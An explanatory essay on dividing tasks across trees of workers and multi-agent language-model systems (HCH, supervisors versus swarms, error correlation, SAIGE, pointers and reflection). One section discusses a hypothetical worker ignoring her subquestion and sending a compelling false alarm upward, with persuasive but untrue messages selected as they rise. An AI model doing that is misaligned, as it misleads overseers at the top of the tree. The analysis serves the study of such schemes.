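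The swarm did slightly better than the supervisor throughout and used fewer tokens. Fu-Hinthorn attributes this to "translation", meaning that the supervisor restated the subagent's replies, sometimes incorrectly. His team then made three changes to the supervisor, including letting it forward a reply without rewriting it. With all three changes, its score rose by nearly 50 percent.

Only one subagent had anything to contribute to each task, so the supervisor had nothing to combine. The benchmark is therefore a good test of relaying, because any difference between the supervisor and the swarm is a loss from passing through the centre, but a poor test of a parent that has to integrate findings. It is also LangChain's own benchmark, run on an older model, and the improved supervisor is part of the company's software. LangChain had little reason to exaggerate the faults of its original version,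 but some reason to exaggerate how well the repairs worked.

### Conclusions without their evidence

An accurate message can still mislead if it leaves out how sure its writer was. James March and Herbert Simon call this *uncertainty absorption* in *Organizations* (1958). Someone in an organisation draws an inference from evidence and passes on only the inference. The next person can't check it, so she has to rely on her trust in the sender and on whether the inference sounds plausible.

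In the delivery example, suppose the warehouse log has two entries that could be the shipment, one on 14 March and one on 19 March. The log child is 80 percent sure that the earlier one is right, but writes only "14 March". The contract child is 90 percent sure that she read the date clause correctly, and the email child is 90 percent sure that she missed nothing. The parent receives three unqualified statements and writes that the supplier was thirteen days late. If the three judgements are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.65, but her answer doesn't show this. If she has a parent of her own, that reader will treat the thirteen days as a fact and base further conclusions on it.

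People absorb uncertainty, passing on conclusions without all the evidence behind them, because a manager who received all the evidence would have to redo her subordinates' work, which would defeat the purpose of having them. The same reason applies in an amplification tree, where the parent has even less room for the evidence.

Reporting a probability with each answer takes only a few words and would help, but it doesn't show whether the answers share a source of error. If two children relied on the same faulty log entry, a parent who multiplies their probabilities will wrongly treat their errors as independent. To notice the connection, she would have to know what each conclusion rested on, which the short answers left out.

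### Which messages rise to the top

Some critics of HCH worry that compelling messages will move up the tree whether or not they are true. For example, a worker deep in the tree might ignore her subquestion and write that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, with an argument to support it. If her parent finds the argument compelling, the parent passes it on, and so may the next parent up. At each level, parents choose among competing messages and pass on the ones they find hardest to leave out. The critics add that this can happen even if every worker means well and simply passes on what strikes her as important.

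Suppose each parent passes on a compelling false alarm with probability 0.9 and a dull true finding with probability 0.3. In a tree with three layers below the root, a leaf's message must get past two parents to reach the root. The alarm gets through with probability 0.81 and the dull finding with probability 0.09, so the alarm is nine times as likely to arrive. With ten layers, the message must get past nine parents, and the alarm is 3⁹ (nearly 20,000) times as likely to arrive. A tree that size would also have so many leaves that even very rare kinds of message would turn up.

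Defenders again point to the workers' shared goal. Critics accept that this would help but say it would not stop the selection. People play down evidence against their own answers by reflex, even in small teams where everyone gets along, and a claim is more likely to be passed on when no counter-evidence is visible. Some defenders answer that the workers need not be faithful imitations of people, and could instead be AI systems trained to do a task, without most of the human wants that produce such reflexes. This assumes that somebody knows how to train them that way.

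Plentiful labour for checking might not solve this either, because the critics think designing good checks is about as hard as the alignment problem the tree was meant to help with.

Experiments would help more. If workers could test a good share of the subquestions empirically, a catchy false claim would often fail before it spread far, and at least one critic agrees that this would make him much more optimistic. He also expects that copies of himself would watch for such messages and probably cope, but he gives this little weight because most people would expect the same of their own copies, and he thinks most of them would be wrong.

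Using copies of one person also weakens a protection that human organisations have. When different people hold the positions above a leaf, an argument that fools one of them may not fool the next. If two parents each independently have an even chance of being fooled, a misleading argument gets past both with probability 0.25. If the parents are copies of one person, an argument that persuades the first will probably persuade the second, so the probability is closer to 0.5. Seeing different subquestions reduces this correlation somewhat.

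This argument is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly. The telephone experiments are related, since their drift towards attractors shows that small preferences add up over repeated messages, but those chains had only one message at each step, so messages did not compete. The argument is also strongest for very deep trees. With two or three layers, a sceptical root who can ask for the evidence could largely handle false alarms.

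### How far a parent's mistake reaches

The position that lets a parent combine her children's findings also means she can pass her own mistakes down to all of them at once. If the buyer writes in all three questions that the contract is with a different firm, each child will look for the wrong name, and their three answers will be consistent with one another despite the error.

Suppose each worker in the tree with 25 leaves and five middle parents has a 5 percent chance of making a mistake that spoils her own work and everything below her.

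| Who makes the mistake | Leaves spoiled by one mistake | Average leaves spoiled per run | Chance of at least one such mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 25 | 1.25 | 5% |
| A middle parent | 5 | 1.25 | 23% |
| A leaf | 1 | 1.25 | 72% |

On average each layer does the same amount of damage, because layers nearer the top have fewer workers but each one affects more leaves. Leaves make mistakes in most runs, but each mistake spoils one answer, and a parent may notice it because it doesn't fit with the others. In one run out of twenty, the root makes a mistake that spoils every answer, and nothing looks out of place because all 25 leaves started from the same wrong premise. A designer who can check only some of the work therefore has good reason to devote much of that checking to the root's questions before they go out.

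Isolation protects siblings from one another's mistakes, but Park and colleagues' results suggest that siblings lose more than they gain from it. In some of TeamGym's arrangements, participants could read earlier messages and sometimes built on errors in them. Deleting the passages that did so raised success by 1.3 to 7.6 points, and the rise was statistically significant only for the larger of the two models that served as participants. Participants who could read one another's messages also sometimes drew correct conclusions by combining two participants' facts. Adding such conclusions to the record raised success by 5.7 to 17.7 points, and in every comparison this effect was larger than that of the deletions.

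Isolated children can catch an error in the parent's question only if one of them has a document that contradicts it. That child can point out the contradiction in its answer. The parent then has one objection and several answers that agree with its question, and has to work out that they agree because it told every child the same thing.

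## When does a single point of integration help, and when does it hurt?

Agreement between siblings is good evidence only if they could have made different mistakes. Siblings who never talk can't persuade one another of a wrong answer, so the isolation that hid Schedule B from the parent also helps keep their errors independent.

### Errors that cancel out

Suppose a parent puts the same question to b children and averages their estimates. Let σ² be the variance of one estimate, which measures how widely it scatters around the right value, and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two children. The variance of the sum has b terms of σ² and b(b − 1) terms of rσ². Dividing by b² gives the variance of the average:

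σ² × [r + (1 − r)/b]

With nine siblings, the bracket is 1/9, or 0.11, if their errors are unrelated (r = 0), and 0.38 if r = 0.3. If one child's estimate of what a late delivery cost the buyer is typically off by £30,000, the average of nine is off by about £10,000 when r = 0 and £18,000 when r = 0.3. With r = 0.3, adding more siblings hardly helps, because even a thousand would leave an error of more than £16,000.

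A designer can estimate r for right-or-wrong answers by giving two copies of a worker the same hundred questions with known answers. Suppose each copy gets 20 wrong. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 4. If both are wrong on 12, then r = (0.12 − 0.04)/(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5, and nine siblings are worth slightly less than two independent ones.

Copies of one model raise r because they learned from the same data and tend to interpret a question the same way. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) reports an extreme case. Groups of sixteen copies of one language model searched a square grid for its highest point, with no information about where it was. The copies opened at the exact centre in 7,677 of 7,680 cases, so a group almost always learned no more from its first move than a single copy would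 have.

On ordinary questions, copies usually vary more than this. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi compares results that Choi and colleagues published in 2025 for 14 combinations of model and benchmark. A single run was right 67.0 percent of the time, and a majority vote of five separate runs was right 74.7 percent of the time. After the same five agents debated their answers, accuracy was 71.5 percent, so in these tests debate lowered accuracy by about three points. Every agent had the same information, so they could share only their opinions.

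Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also works out when discussion should help. Suppose in each round a wrong agent becomes right with probability u, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability v. Discussion raises average accuracy only while it is below u/(u + v). With u = 0.3 and v = 0.1, the threshold is 75 percent, so agents who start at 50 percent rise to 60 after one round, and agents who start at 90 percent fall to 84. The model assumes u and v stay the same however many peers are right, which is unlikely. If many agents make the same mistake, the majority will pull the others towards that mistake.

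Better models may not solve this. The position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) claims that large models reach near-total consensus and correct hardly any errors when they interact, while small ones stay more independent. It attributes this to large models giving more persuasive reasons for their answers. If so, isolation becomes more useful as models improve, though copies of a better model could still make the same mistake without interacting.

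### Searching apart

Isolation can also keep a group from settling on a solution too early. In *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007), David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated groups whose members could copy solutions from the people they were connected to. On complex problems, where a solution can be better than all similar ones and still far from the best, sparsely connected groups could beat densely connected ones. Good solutions spread more slowly in the sparse groups, so members kept trying different things for longer.

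*Collaborative Learning in Networks* (Mason and Watts, 2012) found that groups of people earned more when the paths between members were shorter, even on complex maps. Groups of sixteen searched a map for high payoffs over fifteen rounds, and each person saw the moves and payoffs of three neighbours. Across the eight networks tested, the average number of steps between two members ranged from 2.20 to 3.87. Mason and Watts thought the reason was that people copy their neighbours only partly and imprecisely, so a group kept some variety even when information spread quickly. Later work by Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) supports the idea that the best network depends on how its members learn from each other.

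He and colleagues repeated this experiment as a grid search with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, using the same eight networks and 60 new maps. With the default prompt, path length made no detectable difference. They then added one sentence telling each agent to choose its first point at random. With that sentence, each additional step of average path length was associated with a payoff 1.37 points lower on a scale of 100 (p = 0.003), the same direction as in the human groups. The added sentence also raised the average payoff by 9.4 points, more than three times the difference between the best and worst networks.

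The agents also copied more than people and chose less well what to copy. They moved close to a neighbour's last position in 77 percent of cases (86 percent with the added sentence), compared with 54 percent for people. How often an agent copied correlated only weakly with its payoff (0.25, compared with 0.69 for people). By the end, the agents were 2 to 3 cells apart on average, while the people were 10 cells apart. These results come from one model and one prompt. They also don't support Lazer and Friedman's prediction, because longer paths didn't help on the harder maps either.

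These networks differ from a tree, in which siblings can't see each other's work and the parent sees all their answers. In the closest human evidence, Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) found that groups who communicated intermittently could do better than groups in constant contact, because the breaks restored independent exploration. A parent similarly alternates between independent work and communication when it asks several children to search separately, compares their findings, and asks a second round of questions based on the best result. This helps little if every child starts in the same place, so the parent should give them different starting points or tell them to choose at random.

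### The parent as a checker

When siblings do different parts of a task, their errors don't cancel out, and one bad part can spoil the whole. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a simple model. If n workers each make a mistake with probability p, and any mistake spoils the result, the result is wrong with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With three workers and p = 0.1, that is 27 percent. If the parent catches half of the mistakes, the probability falls to 1 − 0.95³, or 14 percent. The result's error rate is never more than n times a single worker's.

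The largest test of whether a central checker helps in practice is by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. A January 2026 summary by Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, covers the earlier version, with 180 configurations on four benchmarks. The current version has 260 configurations on six, where a configuration is one model in one architecture on one benchmark. Kim and colleagues used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and matched the total reasoning tokens across five architectures:

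- A single agent does the whole task.
- In the independent architecture, three agents work alone and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.
- In the centralised one, an orchestrator questions three subagents for up to five rounds.
- In the decentralised one, three agents debate for three rounds.
- The hybrid has an orchestrator and also lets the subagents talk.

The centralised architecture is close to strong HCH with one layer, and the independent architecture resembles a parent who pastes three answers one after another.

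| Architecture | Average success | Failures relative to a single agent | Trace-level error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |

The last column, which Kim and colleagues emphasise, measures the extra work that coordination failures cause, as they estimate it from the tokens in each run. It does not mean that independent agents make seventeen times as many mistakes as one agent. Even in the simple model, three workers can make at most three times as many. By Kim and colleagues' own count of failed tasks, the factor is only about 1.1 to 1.3, and the success rates in the table give slightly less. Once they controlled for other features of the architectures, this amplification no longer had a significant association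 with success.

The orchestrator caught errors. Agents in the independent architecture left out facts they needed and had already established in 24.1 percent of cases, compared with 8.3 percent under an orchestrator. Contradictions fell from 16.8 to 9.1 percent. But the centralised system was no more successful on average than a single agent with the same number of reasoning tokens, and it took 27.7 turns instead of 7.2. So a parent does better by checking answers than by merely collecting them, but on average the gain from checking only roughly offsets the loss from splitting the task.

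An error that does reach the parent can spread faster than one among peers. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models errors like an infection. An error grows early on if βρ > δ, where β is the rate at which agents pick up an error from those they read, δ is the rate at which they correct it, and ρ is a number that is larger for denser networks. For a parent with three children, ρ is √3, or about 1.7, and for four agents who all talk to each other it is 3. With the same β and δ, errors would therefore spread more slowly around a parent. In the experiments, however, errors reached nearly everyone sooner in hub-centred networks than in decentralised ones, which suggests that agents trust a central agent more readily than a peer. Checking the parent's own work is a separate safeguard from having the parent check its children's work, and Kim and colleagues mainly measured the effect of the parent's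 checks.

The orchestrator's ability seems to matter less than the subagents'. In three comparisons on a web-browsing benchmark, a weaker model directing stronger subagents scored higher than a stronger model directing weaker ones, by 21 to 19 percent for OpenAI models, 42 to 37 for Anthropic and 23 to 18 for Google. The gaps are small, and the test covers one kind of task. Centralised teams with mixed models scored 12.6 points below teams made up only of the stronger model, so any benefit from more independent errors was too small to make up for the weaker models' lower ability.

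### Gains and losses by type of task

The averages hide large differences between tasks. The changes in this table are relative to the single agent's success rate.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Centralised | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web browsing (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | 0% | −35% |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 62.9% | −1% | −11% |
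| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −3% | −15% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | −19% | +2% |
| Planning in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | −50% | −70% |

In the financial tasks, one subagent could look at regulatory news, another at company filings and a third at the effects on operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent read the same sources one at a time and less thoroughly. The independent architecture, which divided the work without comparing answers, achieved about 70 percent of the gain over a single agent, so most of the benefit came from dividing the reading and the rest from having the parent integrate the findings.

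In PlanCraft, an agent has to craft an object from the materials it has. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite onto the crafting grid and crafted the wall. An orchestrator instead split the task among three subagents, one for the recipe, one for the inventory and one for the crafting. The first two had nothing useful to do, because the recipe is quick to look up and every agent can see the inventory. The number of tokens was fixed, so messages about the work left fewer tokens for the crafting itself.

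Kim and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time. The rule was correct in 15 of 16 cases on the two benchmarks they added later. However, the centralised team did 81 percent better than a single agent on Finance Agent and 19 percent worse on Terminal-Bench, even though the single-agent success rates on the two are almost the same and both below the threshold.

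The statistical evidence for the rule is also weaker than it looks. The 45 percent threshold is the ratio of two estimates. One of them, the effect of adding agents when the single agent's score is average, is 0.040 with a confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so the threshold could be well above or below 45 percent. The term for the rule itself has a p-value of 0.004, but this rises to 0.105 after correcting for the small number of benchmarks (six). Kim and colleagues call the rule their most robust finding because another term remains significant after the correction, but that term shows only that tasks easier for one agent are also easier for a team.

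Their full equation correctly predicts the best architecture in 87 percent of held-out configurations, compared with 20 percent for guessing. For three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, however, it always predicted the hybrid, which was never the best. These models still gained from centralised or decentralised teams on web browsing. The best team raised the two Gemini models from about 35 to about 49 percent, but GPT-5.2 only from 45 to 48.

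I know of no full replication by an independent group, but Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit, which includes this study, agrees with its average result. Eight studies compared multi-agent systems with a sampled or budget-matched single agent. The mean difference was negative in every one, and the overall mean was −4.2 percentage points.

The losses from adding agents can sometimes be avoided, as one system without a parent shows. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), nobody assigns the work. Agents publish their findings in a shared store, and others build on them. With a nine-billion-parameter model, results kept improving up to 128 agents, while rival systems levelled off or got worse. The paper attributes the rivals' trouble to a reading load that grows without limit as agents are added, which is also the problem for a parent with too many children.

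### Where a task comes apart

To find where a parent should divide a task, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, look at how the task's steps depend on one another, which a benchmark score doesn't show. They represent a finished piece of work as a graph with one node for each step. An earlier step is linked to a later one if removing the earlier result from the agent's history would make the later action significantly worse. A *bridge edge* is a link whose removal disconnects the graph, as is true of every link in a tree.

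The delivery example has six steps when one worker does all of them.

| Step | Needs the result of |
|---|---|
| 1. List the dates and timetables in the contract | – |
| 2. Search the emails for anything that refers to them | 1 |
| 3. Decide which date applies | 1 and 2 |
| 4. Find the shipment in the warehouse log | – |
| 5. Work out when it arrived | 4 |
| 6. Compare the two dates | 3 and 5 |

The graph has six links. Three of them connect steps 1, 2 and 3 in a triangle, so if we cut any one of these, the two steps it joined are still connected through the third. The other three links, from 3 to 6, from 4 to 5 and from 5 to 6, are bridges, which means that cutting any one of them splits the graph. Steps 1, 2 and 3 therefore belong with one worker, and the log can go to another.

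In the original example, the parent split the triangle by giving the contract to one child and the emails to another. The child with the emails had to do step 2 without the result of step 1, so the mention of Schedule B meant nothing to her.

Cutting at bridges also reduces the number of tokens agents read. Suppose each step produces 1,000 tokens, and an agent rereads its whole history before every step. One agent doing all six steps reads 0 + 1,000 + 2,000 + 3,000 + 4,000 + 5,000 = 15,000 tokens. If the work is split, a child that does steps 1 to 3 reads 3,000, a second child that does steps 4 and 5 reads 1,000, and the parent reads their two results, 2,000 tokens, before doing step 6. The total is 6,000. Yuan and colleagues prove that a cut at a bridge never increases the total number of tokens read, as long as the whole graph is known in advance.

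The proof doesn't count the work of writing questions and answers, which matters when the steps are short. Looking up a recipe, moving the diorite and crafting the wall form a chain, and every link in a chain is a bridge. Splitting this chain into three would reduce the reading from three steps' worth to two, but each new agent would need instructions longer than its work. A task can be split at a bridge without losing a connection, but the parts must still be big enough to be worth delegating.

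### Predicting the bridges

An orchestrator doesn't have the finished graph when it starts, so it has to guess where the bridges will be. Yuan and colleagues built SAIGE (Semantic-Aware Incremental Graph Evolution) to do this. After each step, the agent estimates which later steps will need the result. If exactly one will, and the link to it looks like a bridge, the agent starts a subagent on the work beyond the link and waits. Otherwise it carries on alone. Both conditions are necessary. In the delivery graph, only step 3 needs the result of step 2, but the link between them is part of the triangle, so SAIGE should not split there.

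They compared SAIGE with a single agent and three generic multi-agent methods on four benchmarks. These are the scores with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, out of 100.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Generic multi-agent methods | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 76.7 | 67.5 to 71.5 | 75.5 |
| NL2Repo (writing a whole code library) | 48.7 | 41.0 to 47.4 | 49.2 |
| Deep Research Bench II (research reports) | 51.5 | 48.4 to 54.4 | 55.2 |
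| AgentIF-OneDay (everyday tasks) | 53.6 | 52.7 to 65.9 | 71.8 |

On the two coding benchmarks, each generic method did worse than a single agent. In code, a later step often depends on files and outputs from many earlier ones, so there are few bridges. The steps in the other two benchmarks are more loosely connected, and dividing the work usually helped. The pattern was much the same with GPT-5.6 Luna. On Terminal Bench, the single agent scored 77.1 and SAIGE scored 75.1, while on AgentIF-OneDay the single agent scored 62.3 and SAIGE scored 74.4.

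Small differences in such tables deserve little weight. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) reports repeated runs of multi-agent coding with the same setup. When the task let agents organise themselves, one estimated scaling exponent was 1.76 in one session and 2.44 in another, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap. SAIGE's half-point lead over a single agent on NL2Repo could easily be chance, though chance is a less likely explanation for an 18-point gap on AgentIF-OneDay.

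Wrong guesses about bridges can waste work. One task was to build the game *Doom* to run on a simulated processor. The build settings depended on the simulator's memory layout, but the predicted graph missed that link. One agent kept adjusting settings that weren't the problem while another kept rebuilding and testing, and neither had the information that would have ended the cycle. In the delivery example, the parent got an answer, though a wrong one. Here, a failed test after every build showed that something was wrong, but this didn't help because neither agent knew where to look.

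SAIGE also departs from the parent-only rule. Each agent stores its result when it finishes, and other agents look it up when they discover they need it, so they can sometimes repair a missed connection without the parent. When Yuan and colleagues removed this feature, the score on AgentIF-OneDay fell from 71.8 to 66.2, about the same as the best generic method's score. Much of SAIGE's lead therefore seems to depend on letting siblings reach one another's results.

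The main tests allowed at most four agents and one level of subagents. Yuan and colleagues relaxed these limits on two benchmarks, and the scores mostly fell. On AgentIF-OneDay, SAIGE scored 66.4 with two levels, 63.2 with three, and 64.0 with six agents on one level. This partly fits the theory, since tasks on that benchmark had 2.82 bridges on average, and cutting them leaves 3.82 parts. We can learn little from these results, though, about a tree of people with fifteen minutes each, who have to divide the work whether or not the bridges are in convenient places.

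The evidence that bridges explain the results also rests partly on the group's own judgement, because they marked the true bridges themselves after the runs. On AgentIF-OneDay, the bridges SAIGE predicted matched theirs only moderately, scoring 0.66 out of 1 on a measure that accounts for both missed and false bridges. More accurate predictions went with better scores per token, which is encouraging but doesn't show that accuracy caused the improvement.

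### A test before splitting a task

A bridge guarantees that only one result has to cross from one part to another, but not that anyone will recognise it. In the coin puzzle, each child's bit goes straight to the parent, so both links are bridges, and a child who has to decide for herself what is relevant still reports nothing. The same is true of the company that wants to know whether its loan may fall due. The contract and the rating letters connect only at the last step, so the graph says they can go to separate children, although each child has reason to leave out the fact that matters. A test therefore has to cover what the parent will ask for as well as how the steps connect:

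1. Could one worker read all the material, and would she usually get the answer right? If so, leave the task whole. If several attempts would help, put the same question to separate workers and compare their answers, after checking on known cases how often they make the same mistake.
2. Write down the steps and draw a line wherever one needs another's result. Mark the parts you would hand out. If a part can't finish without something that another part finds along the way, keep the two together.
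3. For each line that crosses between parts, write down now what will have to cross it, such as "the delivery date that applies". If you can't say what it will be, ask for everything of that kind, or plan to go back to the child with a second question.
4. Compare the length of each part with the length of the question and answer it would need. If they are about the same, do the part yourself.

The loan question passes the second step but fails the third, because the parent can't name the clause in advance. She can name the kind of clause, though, so she could ask the contract child for every condition that would let the lender demand repayment, whether or not it seems to apply, and the ratings child for every rating change this year. Both lists are short, and she would then see the clause and the downgrade together.

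## What can a parent do to connect its children?

Asking each child for a complete list works only when the lists are short. If the loan contract had four hundred conditions instead of forty, the parent could not read them all. The contract child could look for the condition that matters, but only if the parent told her about the downgrade.

David Obstfeld's *Getting New Things Done* distinguishes three ways a human broker can deal with the people on either side of her, and a parent can do something like each of them. She can exploit the gap between two people, as Simmel's *tertius gaudens* does. She can act as a *conduit*, passing on what one person knows without trying to change how the two are related. Or she can be a *tertius iungens*, "the third who joins", who introduces strangers or helps people who already know each other to work together.

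### Keeping children apart

Simmel's third party doesn't have to be strong to profit from a division. In *The Number of Members as Determining the Sociological Form of the Group*, Simmel (1902) points to small parties in parliament, which can set hard terms when two large parties are evenly matched. A buyer benefits in the same way from competing sellers, until the sellers form a coalition. He gives a similar explanation for the power of the English kings after the Norman Conquest. The Normans and Anglo-Saxons had different laws and could not unite around one, and royal power declined as the two peoples merged.

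A parent that asks all its children at once keeps them apart without exploiting them. It does this so that they finish sooner and their errors stay more independent. Kwon and colleagues prefer to call a broker who keeps people apart *tertius separans*, "the third who separates", because brokers can also gain by joining people.

Simmel gives an example of a drawback of separation that could also arise in a tree. When landlords in Bohemia divided a peasant holding in two, they were tempted to demand more than half the old labour service from each half, and in 1751 the government had to forbid it. Similarly, two children who share a question can each end up doing more than half the work. The contract child and the ratings child might both look up what the agency's grades mean, without knowing that the other had done so.

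### Joining people in a car company

Obstfeld thinks that people in open networks, whose contacts don't know each other, hear new things but have trouble getting such different people to act together. He calls this the "action problem". People in dense networks cooperate easily but keep hearing the same things, which he calls the "idea problem".

In a 2005 study, Obstfeld looked at who takes part in innovation in a division of about 1,000 people designing a new car at a Detroit carmaker. According to AcaWiki's *Social networks, the tertius iungens orientation, and involvement in innovation*, he surveyed all 440 professional employees, and 152 (35 percent) replied. He had identified 73 innovations in the design work, and he asked people which ones they had worked on and how involved they were. The survey also measured how inclined each person was to bring others together and how many structural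 holes their network contained.

Obstfeld found that people who were more inclined to connect others were more involved in innovation, as were people with fewer structural holes in their networks. The second finding seems to be the opposite of Burt's, but Burt had managers' ideas rated, whereas Obstfeld measured involvement in innovations the division was already pursuing. Kwon and colleagues reconcile the two kinds of finding by arguing that separation gives a broker access to new information, while connecting people helps to integrate ideas and carry them out.

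The study doesn't show that joining causes involvement, since people who work on many projects have more occasions to introduce colleagues. It also measured people's involvement, not whether the innovations succeeded. Later work on biomedical scientists is consistent with this finding, though. According to *Not all bridges are equal* (2025), two researchers in identical network positions can get very different results depending on whether they actively connect others.

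Obstfeld's result is probably more relevant when several subagents write software whose parts have to work together than when the answer to a question is already in the documents. The loan question is closer to an idea problem, because nobody has to be persuaded to act once the clause and the downgrade are seen together.

### Carrying findings from one child to the next

In a *relay*, a parent includes one child's finding in her question to another. For the loan question, the parent asks the ratings child for every rating change this year and learns that the agency cut the rating to BB in May. She then asks the contract child, "The company's rating fell to BB in May. Does any clause take effect at that grade?" The contract child can now look specifically for clauses tied to a BB rating, however many conditions the contract has.

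The order matters because the first child always works without the other's finding. It is better to start with the ratings child, because that child has one change to report and the contract child has dozens of conditions.

Suppose each turn of work takes fifteen minutes and, as Ought prefers, a new worker takes over the parent's notes after each wait. If the parent asks both children at once, writing the questions takes one turn, answering them takes two and combining the answers takes one, for a total of four turns in 45 minutes. Asking in sequence takes five turns and 75 minutes. If she asks both at once and notices the downgrade only when she reads the answers, she has to ask the contract child a second question, which brings the total to six turns and 75 minutes.

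The differences are larger with ten children, who have 90 possible directions in which one child's finding could pass to another.

| How the parent asks ten children | Turns of work | Time | Directions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 12 | 45 minutes | 0 |
| One after another | 21 | 5 hours 15 minutes | 45 |
| All at once, then all again with the first answers | 23 | 1 hour 15 minutes | 90 |

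Asking every child twice looks best, but the parent would have to copy the other nine children's findings into each of the ten second-round questions. At 100 tokens per finding, she would write 9,000 tokens in one turn, more than a worker with an 8,000-token context can hold. She could copy only the findings that seem relevant to each child, but she would have to guess which ones those are.

A second round also lets the parent handle disagreements differently. Simmel distinguishes an arbitrator, who decides a dispute, from a mediator, who leaves the decision to the parties. A parent that picks one of two conflicting answers acts as an arbitrator. If it instead sends each child the other's reasons and asks again, it acts more like a mediator, and may learn, for example, that one child misread a date.

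Human brokers often carry information themselves when a contact is brief. Quintane and Carnabuci (2016), in *How Do Brokers Broker?*, argue that brokers broker largely through short-term interactions outside their long-term networks. In those interactions, they are more likely than people in dense networks to act as intermediaries between the two parties. In the basic tree, every contact between parent and child is also brief.

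An early OpenAI system relayed findings between subtasks automatically. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues cut a book into passages, had a model summarise each one, and then had it summarise the joined summaries until one remained. A passage from the middle of a novel may make no sense to a reader who doesn't know the characters, so the system put the summaries of earlier passages at the same level before each new passage. Nobody had to decide which subtasks to connect, because every passage needed the same kind of context.

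The relay ran only forwards, so a summary of chapter two could not reflect what chapter thirty revealed. The finished summaries matched the average quality of human-written ones for about 5 percent of books. This was notable for models of the time, but it doesn't show how much the relay contributed.

Ought describes a way to send findings back to children that have already answered. In its *persistent* version of the tree, a worker's page of question, notes and answer stays open after she replies. If somebody edits the question, the system marks the page as stale and another worker revises the answer, which makes the parent's page stale. The parent could then add the downgrade to the question that the contract child had already answered. However, there is no obvious point at which to stop revising, and the system needs a rule for choosing which page to revise next, because no worker sees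 more than one.

### Passing a pointer instead of a copy

Ought introduced pointers for tasks where the material is too big to copy into a question, such as sorting a list of a million items. A worker can pass on a pointer without reading the material it refers to.

In the loan case, the parent writes a question that includes the contract and the rating letters, each in square brackets. The child sees something like "Does anything in #1 take effect because of #2?" She can open #2 and read the letters, or leave it closed and ask a child of her own, "What is the latest rating in #2?" A long text like the contract opens a few sentences at a time, with a pointer to the rest, so no worker has to read more than she has room for.

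The text behind a pointer never changes, so siblings can read the same material without being able to write to one another.

Pointers also spare the parent from copying its children's answers. In the second round with ten children, the parent can give every child the same list of ten pointers to the first answers. At ten tokens per pointer, this takes 1,000 tokens instead of 9,000. The forwarding tool that Fu-Hinthorn gave LangChain's supervisor similarly lets the supervisor pass on a subagent's reply without rewriting it.

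*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) uses the idea on a larger scale. The system stores a long input as a variable in a programming session, and the model writes code to search it, look at parts of it and call a model on chosen pieces. The results are also stored as variables, so the parent's code can place one child's complete answer in another child's question without the parent reading it. Zhang and colleagues report that the method handles inputs up to about a hundred times longer than the model's context window. This is good evidence that pointers overcome the limit on reading. It is weaker evidence on whether connected siblings do better than separate ones, because a program can also divide a text among children who never see each other's answers.

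Strong HCH adds pointers to workers, so once the ratings child has read the letters, the parent can give the contract child a pointer to the ratings child. When the contract child reaches a clause that depends on the rating, she can ask the ratings child, "Is the rating below BBB?" This would also solve the coin puzzle, because a child who doesn't know that her digit matters can still answer a direct question about it.

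This introduction is limited because Ought treats each state of a worker as fixed. A conversation creates a new version of the ratings child and leaves the version the parent knows unchanged. When the contract child mentions the clause to the ratings child, the parent will hear about it only if the contract child includes it in her own answer.

### Knowing whom to connect

Relays and pointers both depend on the parent suspecting that one child could use what another has. Human brokers are not good at this. Kwon and colleagues cite Freeman's finding (1992) that people tend to see ties in their network where there are holes. A parent who has just read about the downgrade could similarly forget that the contract child hasn't read about it. People may be able to learn to spot holes, which Janicik and Larrick studied in 2005.

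A child with fifteen minutes can't open 25 documents, even if the parent gives it pointers to all of them. In the delivery example, the email child would have opened the contract only if "Schedule B" had puzzled her. A short label on each pointer, such as "contract, with two alternative timetables", might have been enough.

Ought's *reflection* lets workers look for connections that the parent missed. A command turns the whole tree, with its questions, notes and answers, into a data structure. A worker can refer to this structure by pointer and start new workers to examine parts of it. If the structure includes the workers above her, a child who isn't sure which unit her parent wants can look at what the parent is trying to do instead of asking.

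Reflection could also recover facts that children left out of their reports. The contract child may have noted the repayment clause on her page but left it out of her answer. The parent could ask a group of workers to compare the children's pages two at a time and return any pair of facts that matter together. With 25 leaves this means 300 comparisons, which is a lot of work but possible if labour is unlimited. Reflection can't recover something that a child noticed but never wrote down.

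Larger connections are harder to find this way because each worker who inspects the record sees only a small part of it, so they could all miss a problem spread across many pages. Ought sees a possible bootstrapping problem. If the tree could reason about large computations, its designers could use that ability to fix whatever stops small pieces of thinking from adding up to a solution. But the tree would have to do this reasoning in small pieces too, and it may not be able to unless it can already reflect on large computations.

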